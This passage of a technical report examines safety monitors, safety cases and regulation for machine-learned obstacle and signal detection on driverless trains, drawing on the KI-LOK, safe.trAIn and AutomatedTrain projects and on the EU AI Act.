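| Yes | Off | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Yes | On, except for stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 |
| Yes | On | 63.0% | 216.8 |

With neither check, every run was safe because the train hardly moved. The network kept detecting stop signals that were not there, and the train halted at the first one. The sign checker alone removed all the false detections, so the train could move, but more than a third of the runs ended in danger. With the map alone, the train made more progress and fewer runs ended in danger than with the sign checker alone.

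Using both checks was less safe than using the map check alone, which surprised the researchers. They traced the problem to signals that changed as the train approached. Suppose the network correctly reads "proceed", and the signal then goes back to stop. The network detects the change, but the checker wrongly rejects the new reading. The map check does not intervene, because the train has already detected a signal where it expected one. The train therefore keeps its permission to proceed and passes the stop signal.

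When the researchers exempted stop signals from the sign checker, safety returned almost to the level of the map alone. With 500 runs each, the remaining difference of 2.4 percentage points could easily be chance. A monitor should therefore be able to refuse permission to proceed but never cancel an order to stop. In this experiment, that rule also removed the checker's benefit, because many of the network's errors were false stop signals.

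Gruteser and colleagues found that the checker had particular trouble confirming some real stop signs. One reason may be the rule on angles, which allows a difference of 20% of the angle itself. That is 9° for a sign at 45° but almost nothing for a stop sign at 0°. Half-discs at 1° and 2° would fail under the published formula. An engineer could fix this by setting the tolerance as a fixed number of degrees.

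The unsafe runs do not predict how a real train would perform. The team did not try to build the best possible network, because it wanted errors to study, and the simulation used separate images instead of complete journeys. The comparison between the checks is still useful. The train went further and more safely with the map check alone than with both checks together. In their final report, Leuschel and colleagues say that the two checks together greatly increase the distance the train can safely cover, which is true compared with using neither.

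Checking detections against a map works for signals because they stand in known places, so a missing detection is a warning. No map shows where a person or fallen tree will be, so this check cannot reveal a missed obstacle.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

A monitor can also check the input instead of the answer, using out-of-distribution detection to test whether an image resembles the training data. One method that Großmann and colleagues describe, surprise adequacy, compares the values the image produces inside the network with those the training images produced. If the difference is large, the train can treat the network's answer as unreliable and slow down.

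The monitor should help with a snowstorm or a damaged lens, either of which changes the whole image. It is less likely to catch a distant obstacle. The adult 1 km away in the earlier example covers about 120 pixels, perhaps one in 80,000, so the image as a whole looks much like one of an empty track. The monitor can also reject harmless images, such as one showing a new station building that the network handles well.

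SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project, included such monitors in its designs for trains, cars and spacecraft. It ran from October 2022 to September 2025 with six partners, according to AIODP, a European portal for AI research. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on the EU's research database, describes three problems that the monitors look for:

- The input differs from the training data, such as a dog in front of a system trained only on people.
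- The input looks familiar, but the network is still unreliable on it.
- The input contains too little information, for instance because two objects overlap.

The project also distinguished designs by how much they rely on the network, which may only supply extra information, help manage safety, or carry out the safety function itself. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) reports that in the main demonstration, AI influences decisions but does not make them alone. Engineers can swap the framework's components for prediction, supervision and fault diagnosis, and the project adapted the framework to its railway case.

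In that case study, the Spanish research centre IKERLAN worked on a driverless train that detects people and obstacles on the track and near the doors, and estimates their positions. AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) explains that IKERLAN simulated the inputs and outputs to avoid buying costly equipment. By March 2024 the software ran on the project's chosen computer, but CORDIS gives no detection or false alarm rates. As the project ended, its partner exida published a catalogue of test scenarios, *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025). The railway case is therefore useful as a design, but adds no measured result to KI-LOK's.

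### What a monitor costs

The most visible drawback is unnecessary stops, because a wrong rejection halts the train just as a detector's false alarm does. Engineers could require three rejections in a row before braking, but wrong rejections will tend to occur in a row because successive images are so alike. Waiting two more seconds also means the train travels another 89 m at 160 km/h before braking.

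Slow trains can recover more easily when the checker rejects a correct sign. Many of the correct signs that KI-LOK's checker rejected were too small in the image, or the network had placed the box badly. The sign looks larger as the train gets closer, so a later check may succeed. In a shunting yard the train can approach slowly, but on a main line that would cause repeated delays at signals.

A monitor may also fail under the same conditions as the network. In certified control, the checker uses the same image as the network, so dirt on the lens affects both. Implementing the monitor on a separate computer to a different specification, as CENELEC requires for a safety bag, does not solve this. The risk depends on how the monitor responds when it detects nothing. In the UIC design, when fog hides the rails, the permitted distance falls to zero. A checker that detects obstacles could instead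 treat a foggy line as clear.

Finally, the monitor needs the full SIL of the hazard it guards against, because the safety case does not rely on the network. KI-LOK's checker is a Python prototype that uses a general-purpose image library. For SIL 4, engineers would have to redevelop it under EN 50716, including the outline detection, and run it on a fail-safe computer. The researchers had not yet proved that their program applies its conditions correctly, though they expect the proof to be easy if the outline detection is correct.

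Even a complete proof would not have ruled out the image that met every condition for a stop sign but did not contain one. Engineers would still need tests to measure how often the conditions accept a false detection. If every false detection in the 2025 experiment counted as an independent trial, two acceptances in 30,619 would show with 95% confidence that the checker accepts fewer than about 0.02% of them. If a network falsely reported "proceed" once in 1,000 hours, the checker would then accept a false "proceed" at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band.

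## How complete are the safety cases built so far?

The German project safe.trAIn made the main attempt at a railway safety case for learned obstacle detection, but the case is incomplete. Its engineers listed 22 ways in which machine learning could make a detector unsafe and identified suitable kinds of evidence for 17. They could not show that they had solved four of the other problems, including the gap between simulated and real images, and they judged the last one irrelevant. Assessors from the project's own partners found the method promising but much of the evidence unconvincing.

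### A driverless regional train on a computer

safe.trAIn ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with funding from the German economics ministry. Röhrig lists 16 partners under the leadership of Siemens, among them the Fraunhofer research organisation, two universities, two standards organisations and three inspection companies: TÜV NORD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD.

*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, describes the goal as something between a laboratory system and a prototype. The partners aimed for a safety case that showed how the argument would work, not a complete one.

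The system had to detect people on the track and large objects, such as trees or vehicles, that could injure passengers in a collision. One network marks the track in a camera image, while others detect people and large objects. Fusion software combines their results with lidar (laser distance measurements) to build a model of the surroundings, divided into three zones. The system only observes objects in the outer zone, prepares to react to those in the warning zone, and reacts at once to anything in the danger zone around the train's path.

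Test runs on a working railway are costly and hard to arrange, so the partners built a virtual test field that runs the perception software on real and synthetic images. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) describes how the test field sets up the computers for each test, installs the perception system, runs the scenarios and then clears everything away. The test field also stores the cases that the network got wrong for engineers to use later. Test data arrived late, which delayed the start of the trial assessment of the safety case and was one reason for extending the project by three months.

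### Twenty-two concerns

The safety argument for the learned components follows a method from Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*. A safety concern is a problem specific to AI that could make a system less safe. The method has four steps:

1. Experts in safety, AI and railways list the concerns that apply to the system.
2. They break each concern into concrete goals for this particular use.
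3. They give each goal a verifiable requirement, which the system either meets or does not.
4. Engineers measure the system against each requirement at the appropriate stage of development, and make improvements until it passes.

The table groups the 22 concerns by the evidence that Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, give for them.

| Evidence | Concerns |
|---|---|
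| Measurements on the data or the network | Biased data; inaccurate labels; unrepresentative data; poor division into training and test sets; over- or underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Reviews, documents and established development practice | Inadequate operational design domain (ODD); poorly planned performance requirements; insufficient documentation; too little transparency; untrustworthy data sources; poor understanding of the data; poor model design; integration problems |
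| Tests on the real hardware or in the field | Hardware problems; problems with operational data |
| Not demonstrated | Synthetic data; corner cases; uncertainty; data drift |
| Judged irrelevant | Concept drift |

Zeller and Schnitzer name methods that can produce the evidence for the 17 concerns in the first three rows, but this does not show that the project's detector passed.

Concept drift means the correct answer for a given input changes over time. Zeller and Schnitzer exclude it because people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. Changes in clothing or vehicles would be data drift, in which the inputs change.

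Inaccurate labels are among the easier concerns to handle. If one person marks only the metal rails as "track" and another marks the sleepers too, the network learns from contradictory examples. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore call for written labelling rules, a knowledge test for labellers, and manual checks on a fixed share of the labels. Engineers also train one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on deliberately damaged ones, then compare their performance to estimate how much labelling errors matter.

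### Robustness, from concern to evidence

A detector is robust if it keeps working when conditions change, for instance when dust settles on the lens. Schnitzer and colleagues use the track detector to show how to turn robustness into requirements.

The track detector labels each pixel as track or not track. Its score is the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels correctly marked as track / pixels that are track, marked as track, or both

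Suppose the track covers 10,000 pixels and the detector marks 10,000, of which 9,000 are correct. The union is then 11,000 pixels, and the IoU is 9,000 / 11,000, or about 0.82.

| Goal | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attacks on the network are not relevant to this use | A team of safety, AI and railway experts approves an argument for this | A written argument |
| The detector copes with the difficult conditions in the ODD | The score reaches a set threshold for every condition | Tests on images altered to imitate each condition |
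| Nobody can find an unknown weakness | The score reaches a threshold on images chosen to expose one | A search for such images, called counterfactual analysis |

The conditions for the second goal are sensor noise, difficult light, dirt or damage on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image. For each condition i, engineers create a dataset Dᵢ and require

score(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ

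where vᵢ is a threshold that depends on how likely and how serious the condition is.

These goals are much easier to check than a general demand for robustness, but each has a weak point. The safety case excludes deliberate attacks, based on an assumption about attackers that none of the image tests can check. Schnitzer and colleagues justify the exclusion by citing a risk analysis that rated the likelihood of attacks as negligible, and by pointing to doubts among researchers about whether testing for them helps. CENELEC, however, counts adversarial inputs among its four unsolved challenges.

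The tests for difficult conditions depend on altered images because real ones are scarce. Engineers might darken a daytime photograph to imitate dusk. They then have to show that the detector responds to the altered image as it would to real dusk. This is the synthetic data problem, which the project could not solve, so robustness is less settled than its place in the first row of the table suggests.

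The thresholds are also hard to connect to safety. On straight, level track, the rails form a triangle in the image that narrows to a point at the horizon. If the nearest visible track is d₀ away, the part beyond distance d covers

(d₀/d)²

of the triangle. With d₀ at 10 m, all the track beyond 100 m makes up only 1% of the track's pixels. A detector that lost the track completely beyond 100 m could therefore still score 0.99, although a train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 m to stop.

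Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds for one component could create false confidence, and they want experts to discuss what each result means for the whole system. They do not claim that their example metrics are sufficient.

### What the project could not show

Engineers need synthetic images because they cannot film enough real accidents. Schnitzer and colleagues require the detector to score about equally well on real and synthetic images. They do not consider this sufficient, because the result depends heavily on which images engineers compare, so they also compare the values inside the network to see whether it processes the two kinds of image differently. Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that had adequately ruled out such a difference, and safe.trAIn could not rule it out either. Until someone does, a low miss rate in the virtual test field is weak evidence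 of a low miss rate on the line.

Corner cases are rare or unusual situations, such as a person crouching beside a fallen branch. Engineers need a way to find the corner cases within the ODD and a monitor that reliably detects situations unlike the training data. The project tried a monitor called PROWL, which compares parts of an image with stored examples of the objects in the ODD. Zeller shows it correctly marking a shopping trolley and a signal box as unknown. But it also marks familiar objects as unknown when their main features are hidden, which could stop trains unnecessarily.

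Uncertainty has several sources, including noise in the image and gaps in what the network has learned. Zeller and Schnitzer write that the project did not address this concern, although the fusion software calculated a confidence score for each object. These scores are useful only if they are accurate, so about 90% of the objects rated 90% likely to exist should really be there. Engineers would have to confirm this on independent data.

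Handling data drift would require a monitor that detects in real time when conditions on the line have changed or the detector has become less reliable. Methods for this exist, but the project did not apply them to its train. Detecting a drop in performance is particularly hard on a driverless train because nobody on board reports the obstacles the detector has missed.

### What the assessors concluded

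TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD examined the safety case as an exercise, not for an approval. Both were partners in the project, and TÜV Rheinland had led the work on requirements for the safety case. In a real approval, an assessor is not allowed to belong to the project team. Being partners would more likely make the two organisations lenient than harsh, so their criticism deserves weight.

According to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the system did not achieve its required detection range of 600 m. At 0.7 m/s², that is enough to stop from about 104 km/h. TÜV NORD also found the evidence less mature than is normal for conventional software. Röhrig, writing for TÜV Rheinland, found weaknesses in three parts of the argument:

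- the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds
- the interpretation of heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced the network
- the number of tests and how well they represented real operation

One of the project's own experiments shows how hard such results are to interpret. Engineers measured how strongly the concepts of a vehicle on the rails and a person on the rails each influenced the network's "obstacle" output. In one layer, the two scores were identical. Zeller takes this as a sign that the network was responding to something in the surroundings that both kinds of image shared. He also notes a lack of clear guidelines for interpreting such scores or setting thresholds for them.

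Röhrig was not sure that combining the components improved the system's overall performance. He also writes that the project considered dissimilar detection paths but did not implement them. Meller and colleagues present such paths as a central principle of the architecture and describe a prototype of the software that fuses their results. The assessor's judgement matters more for the safety case, because a redundant path can detect obstacles only if it is implemented.

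The project had not examined whether the training tools were suitable, so neither assessor could rely on evidence about them. TÜV NORD points out that tools matter much more in machine learning than in conventional development, and that their faults are harder to discover. Röhrig wants tool qualification to become a fixed part of the safety argument.

The partners also had to change the structure of the safety case. In a technical safety report under EN 50129, Section 2 covers the evidence that the system works correctly. The project added a "Section 2½" for the uncertainties of learned systems, especially dangerous errors that tests had revealed but engineers could not correct, since retraining to remove one error may cause another. In this section the partners have to argue that the remaining errors are tolerable, although a programmer would normally have to fix a known dangerous error.

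Both assessors consider the approach suitable in principle if engineers apply it more thoroughly. They also expect assessments of learned systems to depend more on the assessor's expertise, because the assessor has to judge an argument written for one particular use. With conventional software, much of the work is checking whether a team followed the rules. Röhrig adds that other projects cannot simply reuse safe.trAIn's procedure.

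### What must engineers check after retraining?

safe.trAIn's development cycle is a form of MLOps, short for machine learning operations, which automates much of the work of training, testing and releasing a model. The project's version combines three processes: developing the train, preparing the data and networks, and building the safety case. After an independent assessment, the train enters service and engineers monitor it. They can then use what they learn to improve the next version.

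Railway change control makes such frequent improvement difficult. Engineers can limit the reassessment of conventional software by tracing which components a change could affect, but this does not help with a retrained network, because any of its outputs may be different. Meller and colleagues therefore require every change to the model or its data to go through the entire assurance process.

The table works out what this could mean if engineers added images of landslips and retrained the detector without changing its design or ODD.

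| Part of the evidence | Work after retraining | Who or what can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Check the new images and the enlarged dataset | Mostly software; experts interpret some results |
| Network tests | Repeat all tests of performance, robustness and explainability | Software, with experts for explainability |
| Complete system | Repeat the scenarios and check the speed on the train's computer | Software and test engineers |
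| Design, ODD and documents | Confirm that nothing else has changed and update the records | Engineers |
| Safety case | Assess the new evidence and the conclusion | Independent assessor |

The project automated part of this work. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)* (Engel and Ortmeier, 2025) describes SafAIre, a platform for evaluating AI models in a standard way. Another tool, nLoop, produced validation reports for the track detector and part of the fusion software. But experts still have to interpret the three-dimensional histograms that one of the data quality measures produces, and no program can replace the independent assessor.

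The need for fresh test data would also limit how often new versions could be released. To support the 1% target, a detector must be tested on at least 299 independent obstacles without missing any. Monthly releases would therefore require at least 3,588 new obstacles a year if engineers never reused a test set. An operator might do better to combine improvements and retrain once a year, although known weaknesses would then stay in service longer.

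Shadow mode lets engineers try a new version on real journeys before it controls the train. The new detector receives live sensor data and records when it would have braked, while the driver or the approved system keeps control. Zeller and Schnitzer suggest using shadow mode to find problems from operational data. It can also reveal false alarms quickly, because nearly every hour of travel includes scenes with a clear track.

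Missed obstacles take much longer to measure. At one dangerous obstacle per 10,000 hours, the fleet of 1,000 trains in the earlier examples would need about seven months to meet 299. Someone also has to notice the obstacles. Shadow mode is therefore most useful while trains still have drivers, because engineers can look for moments when the driver braked or sounded the horn and the detector reported nothing. On a driverless train, the approved detector may have the same blind spots as its successor, and an obstacle that both miss leaves no disagreement in the records.

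### Other methods and borrowed guidance

Tonk and colleagues (2023) at Railenium, a French railway research institute, divide the safety work for an autonomous train into three levels: the whole train, the systems that use machine learning, and the learned software. For obstacle detection, the train might have to avoid hitting people, the perception system might have to detect them within braking distance, and one network might have to mark the track accurately.

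safe.trAIn formally used two levels. Its system safety case followed EN 50129, and its component safety cases used diagrams that link each claim to its evidence. Railenium's middle level would give more prominence to a question that Röhrig found unanswered, namely whether the combined detectors work better than the separate ones.

Neither method comes with ready-made requirements for a SIL. The safe.trAIn partners found more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources on AI and safety, but for most of them there was too little experience to say how to apply them at a given SIL. Three of the documents available to railways come from outside the industry:

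- **AMLAS** (2021), from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, provides patterns for safety arguments at each stage of a learned component's life. safe.trAIn used it in designing its development cycle. The patterns are general and do not assume particular weaknesses of AI, which is the gap that the list of concerns should fill.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** (2024), for road vehicles, covers the choice of AI design, the data, the safety analysis, and verification and validation. Zeller and Schnitzer note that it does not specify the safety requirements that an AI system must meet.
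- **ISO/IEC TR 5469** (2024) covers AI in functional safety across industries. It sorts AI technology into three classes: existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, engineers can identify additional methods for Class II, and no known set of methods is enough for Class III.

ISO and IEC have begun work on the technical specification TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469 that is meant to contain requirements as well as guidance.

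According to TR 5469, learned parameters that are too complex to understand and verify are a major obstacle. Meller and colleagues therefore conclude that developers should divide perception into smaller parts they can test separately, and apply conventional safety methods to as much of it as possible.

Röhrig accepts that a supplier could use TR 5469 or adapt ISO/PAS 8800 to justify departing from EN 50716. The supplier would still have to prove, for its own system, that the chosen measures are effective enough for the SIL. He also warns against copying acceptance criteria from driver-assistance systems in cars, because the train's detector has to replace the driver completely.

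The project wrote two specifications for railways. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines terms for AI in railway applications, so that suppliers, operators and assessors mean the same thing by them. DIN DKE SPEC 99004 explains how to describe an ODD and use it throughout development. It includes a classification of operating conditions for railways, according to *safe.trAIn*, Fraunhofer's final report by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues. The partners adapted ideas from road transport and added railway-specific features.

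A shared description of the ODD helps engineers plan training images, robustness tests and monitoring for each condition. They cannot use it to determine what miss rate is acceptable, and neither document changes the "not recommended" grade in EN 50716.

### Can a list of concerns ever be complete?

In a safety case based on a list of concerns, a problem missing from the list gets no goal, requirement or evidence. Zeller and Schnitzer make a similar criticism of KI-LOK, saying it is unclear whether its evaluation method leads to a complete safety case. They also cite a case study that applied AMLAS to pedestrian detection in cars. Even with a very restricted ODD, the argument became huge, and it was unclear whether it was complete or detailed enough.

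They acknowledge that their own list may be incomplete too. They answer that it reflects current research and is comparable to established ways of identifying hazards, and that engineers should add to it whenever a project reveals something new. Schnitzer and colleagues similarly say that something may get lost when a concern is divided into goals, but that this can happen in any safety case that works down from general claims to particular ones.

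This defence is reasonable, because no railway can prove that its list of conventional hazards is complete either. But conventional lists draw on long experience of accidents and failures. This one comes mainly from research papers and has not yet been tested on a driverless train in regular passenger service on an open line.

The trial assessment has revealed one possible omission from the list of 22 concerns. Both TÜV companies criticised the lack of evidence about training tools, and the list does not include faulty tools. The project could reply that tool qualification belongs to the ordinary software rules, which apply alongside the list. In that case, the safety case needs a systematic check that the list and those rules together cover every problem.

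Even a complete list of requirements would not show how often the detector misses an obstacle. Schnitzer and colleagues state that their method does not estimate the probability of harm, and they regard it as one part of a larger safety case. An engineer who satisfied every requirement would still have to test the whole system on enough independent, realistic obstacles to support the 1% target.

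## What have regulators and railways allowed so far?

Regulators have allowed driverless trains for decades where fences, tunnels or empty country keep most obstacles off the track. Railways can also test detectors on ordinary lines while a driver controls the train and the detector only records. Detectors rarely have authority to brake a driverless train. Germany's AutomatedTrain project demonstrated this in 2026, but only at up to 40 km/h, in a protected environment and with a safety driver on board. EU law does not prohibit operating beyond these limits, but no European rule yet specifies what evidence would be enough.

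| System | What guards against obstacles | Role of an on-board detector | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless metros | Separate or fenced track | Not needed | Passenger service |
| AutoHaul ore trains, Australia | Remote location, protected crossings, staff watching cameras | Not needed | In service since 2018 |
| AutomatedTrain's Stuttgart S-Bahn train | The driver | Records only | Test runs in 2026 |
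| AutomatedTrain's Mireo train | The detector, a protected site and a safety driver | Can sound the horn and brake | Demonstrated in 2026 |

### Driverless trains that do not need learned perception

*Safety First* (Lauthier, 2026), a conference talk on certifying AI for guided transit, reports that driverless systems carry about 25 million riders a day. Lauthier points out that metros have protected track and usually one operator and one fleet of identical trains, whereas a main line has several operators and mixed fleets.

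The United States has few driverless rail systems. Fortune reports that Honolulu runs a driverless elevated line, which will be 19 miles long when complete. Officials in Washington, D.C., have advanced a plan to fully automate one subway line, and Los Angeles is studying an automated underground line through the Santa Monica Mountains. All three would rely mainly on keeping the public off the track.

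The mining company Rio Tinto uses AutoHaul to run driverless trains, each carrying about 28,000 tonnes of iron ore, in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. AutoHaul is a more interesting precedent because its track crosses open land. Australia's rail safety regulator accredited the operation in 2018. Rio Tinto upgraded the public level crossings and installed cameras at the crossings and on the locomotives. Staff watch the footage from an operations centre in Perth.

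AutoHaul keeps the rate of missed obstacles low mainly because few people live near the line, so few obstacles appear. It is good evidence that a regulator will accept a driverless train outside a tunnel. But it is of very little use to a commuter railway, which has to run where people live and so cannot keep obstacles rare in the same way.

### The Stuttgart train in shadow mode

The German economics ministry funded the AutomatedTrain project with about 42.6 million euros from July 2023 to September 2026. Nine partners took part, led by DB InfraGO, which runs Germany's main rail network. They equipped two trains with similar sensors and different software.

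A Class 430 commuter train from the Stuttgart S-Bahn has been fitted with cameras, radar and lidar to detect obstacles. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026) describes its test runs between Esslingen and Kirchheim, which began after the train moved to the area in February 2026. A qualified driver operates the train as usual because it is not authorised to run driverless on the national network. The conversion did not affect the train's existing authorisation, so the detector is allowed to run passively in the background.

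This kind of permission is comparatively easy to get because the engineers only have to show that the new sensors, cables and computers do not disturb the equipment that already protects the train, not that the detector works. They paid particular attention to avoiding such disturbance because the train also carries ETCS.

Shadow mode on one train also provides little evidence about missed obstacles. A train running eight hours a day for seven months, which is generous for a test programme, would collect about 1,700 hours. If a dangerous obstacle appeared once per 10,000 hours on average, the train would have only a 16% chance of meeting one. The same hours are much more useful for counting false alarms. If the detector raised none, engineers could say with 95% confidence that it raises fewer than one per 570 hours or so.

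The recordings may matter more than the test result. *AutomatedTrain*, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's handbook for visitors to the 2026 InnoTrans trade fair, states that the project makes its sensor data openly available to the railway industry. This should ease the shortage of images described earlier, although most of the footage will show a clear track.

### The Mireo, with authority to brake

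The project's other train, a Siemens Mireo, did drive itself. Its task was the short trip between the sidings where trains park and the first platform, where a driver can take over. The trip works as follows:

1. The train starts up, tests itself and reports to the operations centre whether it is ready.
2. After receiving a command, it drives to the platform at up to 40 km/h under ETCS.
3. Its sensors watch the track, and software compares what they detect with a digital map, so that it does not mistake fixed railway equipment for an obstacle.
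4. If an obstacle is present, a separate module decides whether to sound the horn, brake or inform the control centre.
5. After another command, the train returns to the sidings and parks.

The handbook does not state how much of the detector is learned. The partners specified an on-board computer optimised for machine learning but left its development for later.

Siemens tested the train at its own centre in Wegberg-Wildenrath and arranged public demonstrations on a test site in Berlin-Spandau. Siemens' head of rail infrastructure concludes in *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* that fully automated driving "in open rail systems is feasible". Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* places the demonstration itself on an open rail network, but the handbook lists a protected environment among the test conditions. The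 safety driver and the closed site therefore protected people along with the detector, and nobody had to accept the detector as a substitute for a driver.

The low speed also made the detector's task far easier. A train decelerating at 0.7 m/s² stops in 88 m from 40 km/h, but needs about 1.4 km from 160 km/h. In the example camera used earlier, an adult is about 230 pixels tall at 88 m and 20 pixels tall at 1 km. Starting with depots is sensible, but success there is weak evidence that a detector will work at main-line speed.

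TÜV Süd, an independent assessor, examined the system's architecture and requirements, which the partners had developed under the first five of the twelve phases in EN 50126. Those phases run from the first concept to dividing the safety requirements among the parts of the system. Design, integration, validation and acceptance come later. The assessment therefore supports the claim that the partners set the right requirements, but it does not cover whether the detector meets them. The handbook gives neither a SIL nor a miss rate for the detector.

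Siemens also developed a safety platform called AVVO, which controls braking, monitors the train's movement and brings it to a safe state after a malfunction. This helps when a sensor or computer fails in a way the platform can recognise. But if the detector misses a person, it reports a clear track as usual, so AVVO has no malfunction to react to.

Siemens presents the results as groundwork for standards and for later approval. It does not describe them as an approval.

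### What comes next

The next German project, RemODtrAIn, adds a human operator. It has 17 million euros in public funding and 12 participating organisations. According to Siemens' *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations*, the partners will equip an ICE 4 high-speed train so that staff at a depot can drive it over a public 5G network. They also plan to test AI-supported obstacle detection on the Berlin S-Bahn in daily operation. Vehicle testing and validation are due in 2028.

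Remote driving is a practical intermediate step. If a person at a screen remains responsible for the track ahead, the detector can begin as an aid, and engineers can compare its output with the operator's reactions. But safety then also depends on the radio link, so the train needs a safe response to a poor connection, which can leave the operator unable to see the track.

Siemens is also developing two commercial detectors, one for trains and one for stations, which Siemens Mobility's *Perception systems for railways* describes. The station version uses several lidar sensors along the platform, distinguishes people and objects from trains, and can trigger a safety reaction through the metro's train control system. One part of its software interprets the scene, and a separate part makes safety decisions. Detection is easier from a station than from a train because the background doesn't move.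 Both products are still in field tests, and Siemens does not state a SIL for either.

France has been aiming for driverless main-line trains for longer. In 2018, SNCF and industrial partners began a programme to build prototypes of an autonomous freight train and an autonomous regional passenger train. Like the two German trains, these were development vehicles, so they set no precedent for driverless passenger service.

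### What does a SIL certificate for an AI product cover?

Suppliers sometimes advertise AI for railways together with a high SIL. A buyer then needs to know which part of the product the SIL applies to.

Lynx's *AI-Powered Collision Avoidance*, a software supplier's account of an obstacle detection project, is a typical case. Lynx promises precise detection in real time and mentions SIL 4 under EN 50128. But the SIL 4 claim concerns the PikeOS operating system and the SCADE development tools, and would hold even if the detector were useless.

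AutomatedTrain's partner Red Hat has a similar certificate for its in-vehicle version of the Linux operating system. exida certified it to ASIL B, the second lowest of four grades in the road vehicle standard ISO 26262. The certificate treats the operating system as a "safety element out of context", which means that the developers assumed how a customer would use it, and whoever builds it into a vehicle has to check those assumptions. Engineers using it in a train would also have to justify relying on evidence from a road vehicle standard.

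A rough calculation shows how little such a certificate settles. Suppose the operating system fails dangerously once in 10⁹ hours, while the detector misses 1% of obstacles and meets one every 10,000 hours. Then

10⁻⁹ + (10⁻⁴ × 0.01) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour

The operating system accounts for about 0.1% of the total, so making it ten times more reliable would hardly change the total. Halving the detector's miss rate would nearly halve it.

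These certificates still have some value. Lauthier notes that no safety-certified railway computer yet supports AI, and suggests that suppliers look at car platforms certified to ASIL D, the strictest grade. He adds that commercial machine learning tools lack the qualification railways require for T2 and T3 tools. A supplier that solves these problems closes gaps in the safety case, including the one that both assessors criticised in safe.trAIn.

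A certificate for detection itself would have to specify the exact version of the network, the track, weather and speeds covered, the smallest object the network must detect and at what distance, and the tests supporting the claimed miss rate. It would also have to explain why an assessor accepted a technique that EN 50716 does not recommend. If the certificate instead covers a conventional monitor around the network, the buyer should ask what that monitor does when the network misses something.

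### How the EU AI Act reaches trains

The AI Act of 2024 is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws and the product requires third-party assessment. Annex I lists those laws in two sections, and which section a law is in matters for railways.

The act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts and cableways. Section B contains the rail interoperability directive, along with laws on cars, ships and aviation. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a text marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that only a few parts of the act apply to Section B products, mainly the rule that classifies them, a new article on testing, and the articles that amend the sector laws.

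The one-sentence amendment to the rail directive requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain acts under that directive about AI safety components. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A supplier of an obstacle detector for a main-line train therefore has few direct duties under the AI Act. Most of the supplier's duties will come only when the Commission writes them into railway law.

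The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, kept this arrangement. According to its explanatory text, the sector laws are expected to incorporate matching requirements "in due course", without a deadline. The binding sentence in the rail directive is weaker, since the Commission could take a requirement into account and still adapt it heavily.

The amendment also changed three details that affect railways.

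- **Dates.** The sentence in the rail directive has applied since 27 July 2026. The rule that classifies product-related systems as high-risk will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. UNIFE (2025), the European association of rail suppliers, had asked for a pause of 24 months because the necessary standards were late.
- **Definition of a safety component.** A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The explanatory text excludes systems intended only for purposes such as convenience or better performance.
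- **Testing.** Member states may now let suppliers test high-risk Section B products in real conditions.

On a plain reading of the new definition, a detector that can brake a train is a safety component. Software that only saves energy probably isn't, as long as automatic train protection catches its errors. The Stuttgart detector probably doesn't meet the definition while it only records, but would meet it if someone connected it to the brakes.

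The testing rule could help fill the gap between testing on a closed site and full authorisation. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, a country that wants such tests must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The supplier then agrees a test plan with the responsible authority. The authorities and infrastructure managers must cooperate to remove practical obstacles, including problems with track access. Railway law still applies, except for any requirement that would make the test impossible. No country has to offer these tests, and a successful test does not authorise passenger service.

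ERA will play a large part in what follows because it drafts the technical specifications for rail. It could also address learned components in its review of the common safety methods. CRR's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Irish rail regulator already supervises the AI Act's application to cableways, which are in Section A, and is preparing for possible duties on AI in rail.

Even complete incorporation of the AI Act's requirements would leave open the central technical question of what miss rate is acceptable. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so railways would still need to derive a miss rate from the risk, as ATO-RISK and safe.trAIn tried to do. Metros are a separate matter because the rail interoperability directive does not cover them.

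### Britain, the United States and Australia

Britain has chosen not to write special rules for AI on railways. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, says in its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) that its role is "not to regulate AI itself". It expects railways to manage AI risks like other risks, within their existing safety management systems. It also agrees with GBRX, the technology body for Britain's railway, that AI does not need wholly new assurance models.

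The regulator saw a need for better explanation after a review of Britain's main railway safety regulations found that few people in the industry knew about the existing standards and guidance. It therefore planned a digital safety strategy by the end of September 2026 and scheduled new guidance for the last quarter of the year on how the safety regulations and the common safety method apply to AI. The Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, is contributing research on assurance and on how people work with AI.

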